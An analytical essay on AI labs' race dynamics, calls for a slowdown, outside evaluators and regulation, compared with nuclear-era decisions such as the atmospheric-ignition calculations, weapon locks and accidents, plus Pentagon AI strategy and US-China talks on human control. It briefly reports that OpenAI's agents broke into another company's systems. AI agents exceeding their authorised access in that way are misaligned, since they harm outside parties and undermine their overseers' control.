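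The essay proposes three steps. Frontier labs would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which helps rivals check on each other but does not limit anyone's speed.

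Its rivals responded quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman promised to admit evaluators too, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis supported the general direction. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, including METR, that would assess its work.

That response gives some support to what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. But OpenAI had other reasons to admit evaluators after the breach, including pressure from the White House. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects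 that Anthropic encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster as well as to adopt better safety practices. Rivals copying the 14-day wait would be stronger evidence of a Race to the Top, because the wait would slow them down.

The second essay, in November, proposed legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government or licensed testers would examine the model. Outside evaluators and the 60- to 90-day wait would become compulsory. The government could block a release or internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei rejected a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable".

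The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with people's ability to monitor the model. The proposal does not say where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the test, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company could therefore support the proposal without knowing whether it would ever slow the company down.

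The only agreement the companies have signed so far is much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), its four voluntary steps include strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them and a board committee to review the results of both. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties for breaking it and no limit on speed.

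*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Audits may help a company find mistakes like those at OpenAI, but if Gan's model is right, labs would use some of the added safety to go faster. The accord leaves open whether its steps will become law.

A stricter private agreement could break competition law. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to hold safety talks, while Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. Companies that slow down independently after watching one another, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model,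 would face less legal risk than companies that agreed on a speed.

The subscribers' concern is reasonable. When competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may pay the same price for a worse product. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn more by holding back together only if racing is dangerous enough. Real companies might gain from such an agreement even without any danger, because they could spend less on computers and research.

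OpenAI also faces lawsuits over its existing products. Florida sued the company in June, and eight state attorneys general sued in October. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. These cases could make OpenAI more careful about harms to identifiable people, which it can afford to compensate, but they do less to deter it from risking a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

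### Do the companies want safety or protection from competitors?

Company leaders say they need a common rule because none of them can safely slow down alone, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that explanation. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and frontier labs will have to earn a profit on that investment.

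Critics think the companies want to protect their lead. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the September proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. The Chinese analyst Zhang Xiaorong argues in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the leading companies want to turn a short technical lead into a permanent barrier. Liu Dian of Fudan University adds that large companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits more easily than newcomers. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $100 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half.

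The critics have interests too. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and Amodei's plan includes continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. The newspaper points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after the press reported Anthropic's plans for a huge share offering, when talk of responsibility might have made slower growth look better to investors. The timing is only weak evidence that the offering motivated the essay, because the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic researcher's resignation had made AI safety a major news story in the same weeks.

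Anthropic's purchases of computing power are also ambiguous evidence of whether it intends to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that its agreements over the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion. Global Times treats such deals as proof that Anthropic does not intend to slow down, but a company can use the same computers to serve customers or do safety research. The share of computing power used to make models more capable would be much better evidence of its intentions, especially if an outside evaluator checked it.

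Both explanations predict that leading companies will support testing and audits, so that support does not show which explanation is right. The details of a proposed rule can be better evidence. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A follower still catching up might not have to wait, so the rule could shrink the leader's advantage by two or three months. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also argues that federal law should leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would be more likely to ask for a single national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

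However, a company can publish a demanding proposal and then lobby against it once it becomes a bill. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, says technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Researchers could compare the companies' essays with the changes their lobbyists and trade associations request in specific bills. The most informative cases would be rules that restrict the leading companies more than those behind them, such as a limit on the computing power used for AI research. Lifland favours that limit, whereas Amodei prefers to block models that pass danger thresholds without adequate safeguards. That preference alone does not show that Anthropic is protecting itself, because Amodei may sincerely think thresholds reduce risk better.

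Internal records would help most. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to record who made each important decision, who objected beforehand and whether the objection changed anything. A supervisor would see the full record, and the public would get a summary. A lab could start doing this without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. If the subscribers' antitrust suit gets far enough for their lawyers to demand documents, those documents could also show whether executives discussed a slowdown mainly to reduce danger or mainly to save money and hold off competitors.

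Executives may want both safety and commercial success. In the September essay, Amodei argues that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that kept every company in its present position could make the race safer and protect the leaders, so a commercial motive would not make the safety argument wrong.

### How the record compares with the race models

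Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies that firms may keep racing even when they would welcome a rule that stopped them all. In early September, OpenAI released Astra and warned about the pace of development in the same week, which fits the model. But this is weak evidence for it, because a company that wanted a rule to protect its lead would also keep developing until the rule took effect.

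Fudenberg and Koh's model better explains the timing. In the model, an accident that raises firms' estimate of the hazard can move them from racing to pacing if they can observe each other. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work and let in outside evaluators. But OpenAI released new flagship models in September and November, and neither company promised to keep its models from improving faster than its safety work. This restraint was therefore temporary and fell well short of the lasting cooperation in the model.

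OpenAI's pauses can be explained without a model of rivalry. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, its engineers had missed the warning signs, and a second accident could have been more expensive, so even a company with no competitors might have paused. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way because no accident prompted it, although Anthropic had found smaller incidents in its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

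Tan's model helps explain why neither company stopped altogether. A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's can see speed as a way to prevent a disaster. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic this way, reasoning that if Anthropic had an 80% chance of developing AI safely and its competitors only 60%, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But in the same essay he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a similar argument applied to countries.

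OpenAI and Anthropic both lost time between September and November, so each lost less ground to the other than if its rival had continued at full speed. That autumn is therefore weak evidence of how either would behave if a competitor kept releasing models and taking its customers, the situation that the exceptions in their frameworks are meant to cover.

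## What governments have accepted in practice

AI companies have faced these choices for only a few years, but governments have taken large risks for security since the 1940s. The United States has declassified many of its nuclear files, so outsiders can see how officials weighed an unlikely disaster against the danger of falling behind an enemy.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy they released might then heat the air nearby and keep the reaction going until it had burned the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the laboratory's theoretical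 work, checked it and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

Emil Konopinski and two colleagues did a fuller calculation. A fire of this kind spreads only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss comes from radiation that hot electrons emit, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

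No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The physicists considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, because the particles that fusion produces would escape from a much smaller one before giving up most of their energy. Heating it would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. The bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, fissioned about one kilogram.

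The published version of the calculation dates from August 1946, a year after that test. Konopinski and his colleagues still saw a "distant" chance that the air would burn in some way they had not modelled, and they wanted more experiments. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they gave no probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. The remaining danger was that they had overlooked something, which they could not measure by comparing energy gains with losses.

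Weapons scientists did sometimes overlook things. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. But their conclusion about the atmosphere has held up. In 1979 two physicists calculated that igniting even the oceans would require 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb more than a million times as powerful as Castle Bravo.

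### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure in this story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the scientists' estimate was below that limit. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

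Bethe replied in print that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the air. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably gave Buck the number, because Compton lived for another three years and never corrected the article. But in a 1956 memoir, Compton had described a stricter test, under which the bomb must never be built unless the physicists could firmly conclude that it would not explode the air or the sea.

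The evidence therefore supports the claim that Compton took the danger seriously in 1942, but it does not show that he set a numerical limit before the test or that anyone based a decision on such a limit.

The number is still useful as a statement of what risk someone might accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. If a planner had thought that the bomb would save 100,000 lives by shortening the war, the break-even risk would have been 43 in a million, counting only people then alive. Kent reaches a far lower limit for particle accelerators. He calculates that to match the caution of existing radiation rules, the risk of global catastrophe should be no more than one in a million billion per year, even if future generations count for nothing. Much of the difference comes from how much is gained by taking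 the risk, since a physics experiment, unlike a war, can usually wait.

Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity, and American investigators had already found that it was nowhere near having one. The scientists carried on as the war with Japan continued. By then most of them considered the question of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere settled, so Trinity is a poor example of leaders knowingly gambling with the world to beat a rival. It better illustrates how few people may decide whether a risk is acceptable. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, found no evidence that anyone had told the president about the atmospheric risk.

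### Locks that might delay a war

After 1945, officials accepted a risk that was smaller than the end of the world but much more real. A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders it and must never go off otherwise. Every device that helps prevent detonation without an order adds a part that might fail when the weapon is needed. Commanders also feared that a Soviet attack would kill the people who held the codes or cut their communications, leaving the United States with weapons it could not use.

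In December 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with the group, promoted a coded lock that would stop anyone from arming a bomb without permission. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962.

The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, resisted the locks for longer, and the Navy kept them off the warheads on its missile submarines. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the command kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the military had accepted the locks but not removed the risk of unauthorized launch that they were meant to prevent.

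### Accidents and slow repairs

The locks mainly guarded against unauthorised use. Crashes and fires were a separate danger, and the Pentagon acknowledges 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. Bombers also crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and the ordinary explosives in their bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

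In 1968 the Pentagon limited the acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million if the weapon was in a crash or fire. If every weapon had met the second limit, the combined risk from all 32 accidents would have been about 32 in a million. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, doubted that the older weapons came close to meeting that limit, because a fire could let stray current reach the detonators.

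They designed two parts to prevent this. A "strong link" blocks the current unless it receives a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" fails early in a fire and disables the weapon before the heat can destroy the strong link. The first bomb with both entered service in 1977.

Sandia urged the government in 1974 to refit or retire the older weapons, but the Air Force preferred to spend its money on new ones. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with older nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The same week, a technician in Arkansas dropped a tool that punctured a missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded, killing one man and throwing its warhead out of the silo. The older missiles carried by bombers stayed on alert until 1990, when the heads of the weapons laboratories told Congress about their concerns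 and the defence secretary withdrew them.

The safety devices were adopted only after engineers kept pressing for them and a president or Congress overruled the people responsible for combat readiness. Accidents alone were not enough. The last step came as the Cold War was ending, when the country gave up little by keeping its bombers less ready.

### The Pentagon puts speed first

The US military faces a similar trade-off with AI. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, adopted a strategy that treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

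Hegseth wants the newest AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as treating such barriers as "operational risks". The department must also put terms allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, so that a supplier's own restrictions do not limit what the military can do.

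His claim about imperfect alignment compares two expected losses, but the memo contains no estimate of either. Officials must report every month on how fast they deploy AI, and their future funding will depend mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems help. The memo sets no comparable measure of errors or unsafe behaviour. The department may have weighed the dangers more carefully in the memo's classified annex.

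The 30-day target leaves little time to find hidden faults. OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand the first signs of the Hugging Face incident. The harm a missed fault could do depends largely on where the military uses the model. The strategy covers office software for three million staff, where mistakes are usually reversible, and AI agents that would help with tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

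The military has a reasonable case for hurrying, because soldiers may die if an opponent finds targets faster or defends itself better against drones, and some faults are discovered only by using a system. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the department's research chief, thinks it has used too little AI in the past. These reasons support rapid trials more strongly than they support treating testing as an obstacle, because a weapon that misidentifies its target can also kill soldiers.

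### Guardrails and human control

President Trump has also described AI as a contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his September 2026 statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States could start such a race by rushing to build superintelligence first.

Ten days after that statement was reported, President Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged safeguards for AI, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). According to China's account, the two countries could also jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)).

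Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, and that the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

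The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go well beyond President Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

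"Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or that an officer chooses an area in the morning and lets drones select targets there all day. The promise is also hard to check. A country can detect a rival's nuclear test from far away, but the only difference between a drone that needs permission to strike and one that doesn't may be a software setting. Neither leader has announced a way to verify compliance.

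### Two years to write rules in Geneva

On 21 November the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, agreed to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. These weapons can find and attack targets with little or no human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so any of the three could block a stronger text.

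The countries gave themselves two years to "elaborate" an international instrument. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president told reporters (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The president expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that countries could regulate.

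The vote count is weak evidence of which governments are more careful. Many of the 100 have no advanced autonomous weapons and would give up almost nothing under a ban, while the governments that have the technology would lose an advantage and resisted. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have asked for common domestic rules, perhaps because a law would bind all their American competitors and a government could enforce it.

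### How a state's decision differs from a company's

A government rarely has to pay for the harm it causes. The United States began testing nuclear weapons in Nevada in 1951, and fallout drifted over towns downwind. A federal judge ruled for some of the people who had developed cancer, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 1987 because the law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices. Congress did not create a compensation fund until 1990, and the fund paid these residents $50,000 each. A company in the same position would have faced a greater risk of having to pay damages, even if only after a delay as long as DuPont's.

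Voters bear much of the harm, so a government that answers to them should count losses that a company would ignore. It has less reason to count harm to foreigners, such as the people of Spain and Greenland, who could not vote in American elections. Secrecy also weakens accountability, because voters cannot punish a government for risks they have never heard of. The engineer's judgement about the switch at Goldsboro became public in 2013, 52 years after the accident. Many Americans are already worried about AI, but few can know how the military tests its AI systems.

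The benefit of being first is also harder for a state to value. A company can estimate the profit from being first and stop if the expected loss is larger. A state that fears defeat may accept almost any loss for security, and the officials who estimate the threat often work for the organisations that want the weapon.

### Deterrence or luck?

Defenders of the nuclear risks argue that taking them had a valuable benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If keeping bombers ready lowered the yearly chance of a war that would kill 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 100,000 lives a year on average. If an accidental explosion killed a million people, keeping bombers ready would be worth the risk as long as the chance of such an accident was below 10% a year.

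The break-even risk is much lower if leaders might mistake an accident for an attack. It would fall to 0.2% a year if an accidental explosion led to 50 million deaths on average. Nobody knows how likely that escalation was, or how much of the peace was due to deterrence.

Critics reply that the good outcome makes the risks look smaller than they were. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but that record is statistically compatible with a chance of up to about 9% per accident, 90,000 times the Pentagon's limit. Similarly, if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since the first Soviet test would still have been 46%. One close call came in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A catastrophe large enough to end civilisation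 would also leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back will see a history without one.

Even if deterrence justified the danger of having nuclear weapons, it did not make every risk taken with them necessary. The United States eventually installed locks and better electrical parts in much of its arsenal, and doing so did not lead the Soviet Union to attack. Delaying these changes saved money and spared commanders a small loss of readiness, but it prolonged an avoidable danger for decades.

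The deterrence argument also applies only partly to AI. A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy while locked in a bunker, but most military AI is useful only when it is running. Restricting its use therefore gives up more of the benefit, though each day of use is also another chance for it to fail.
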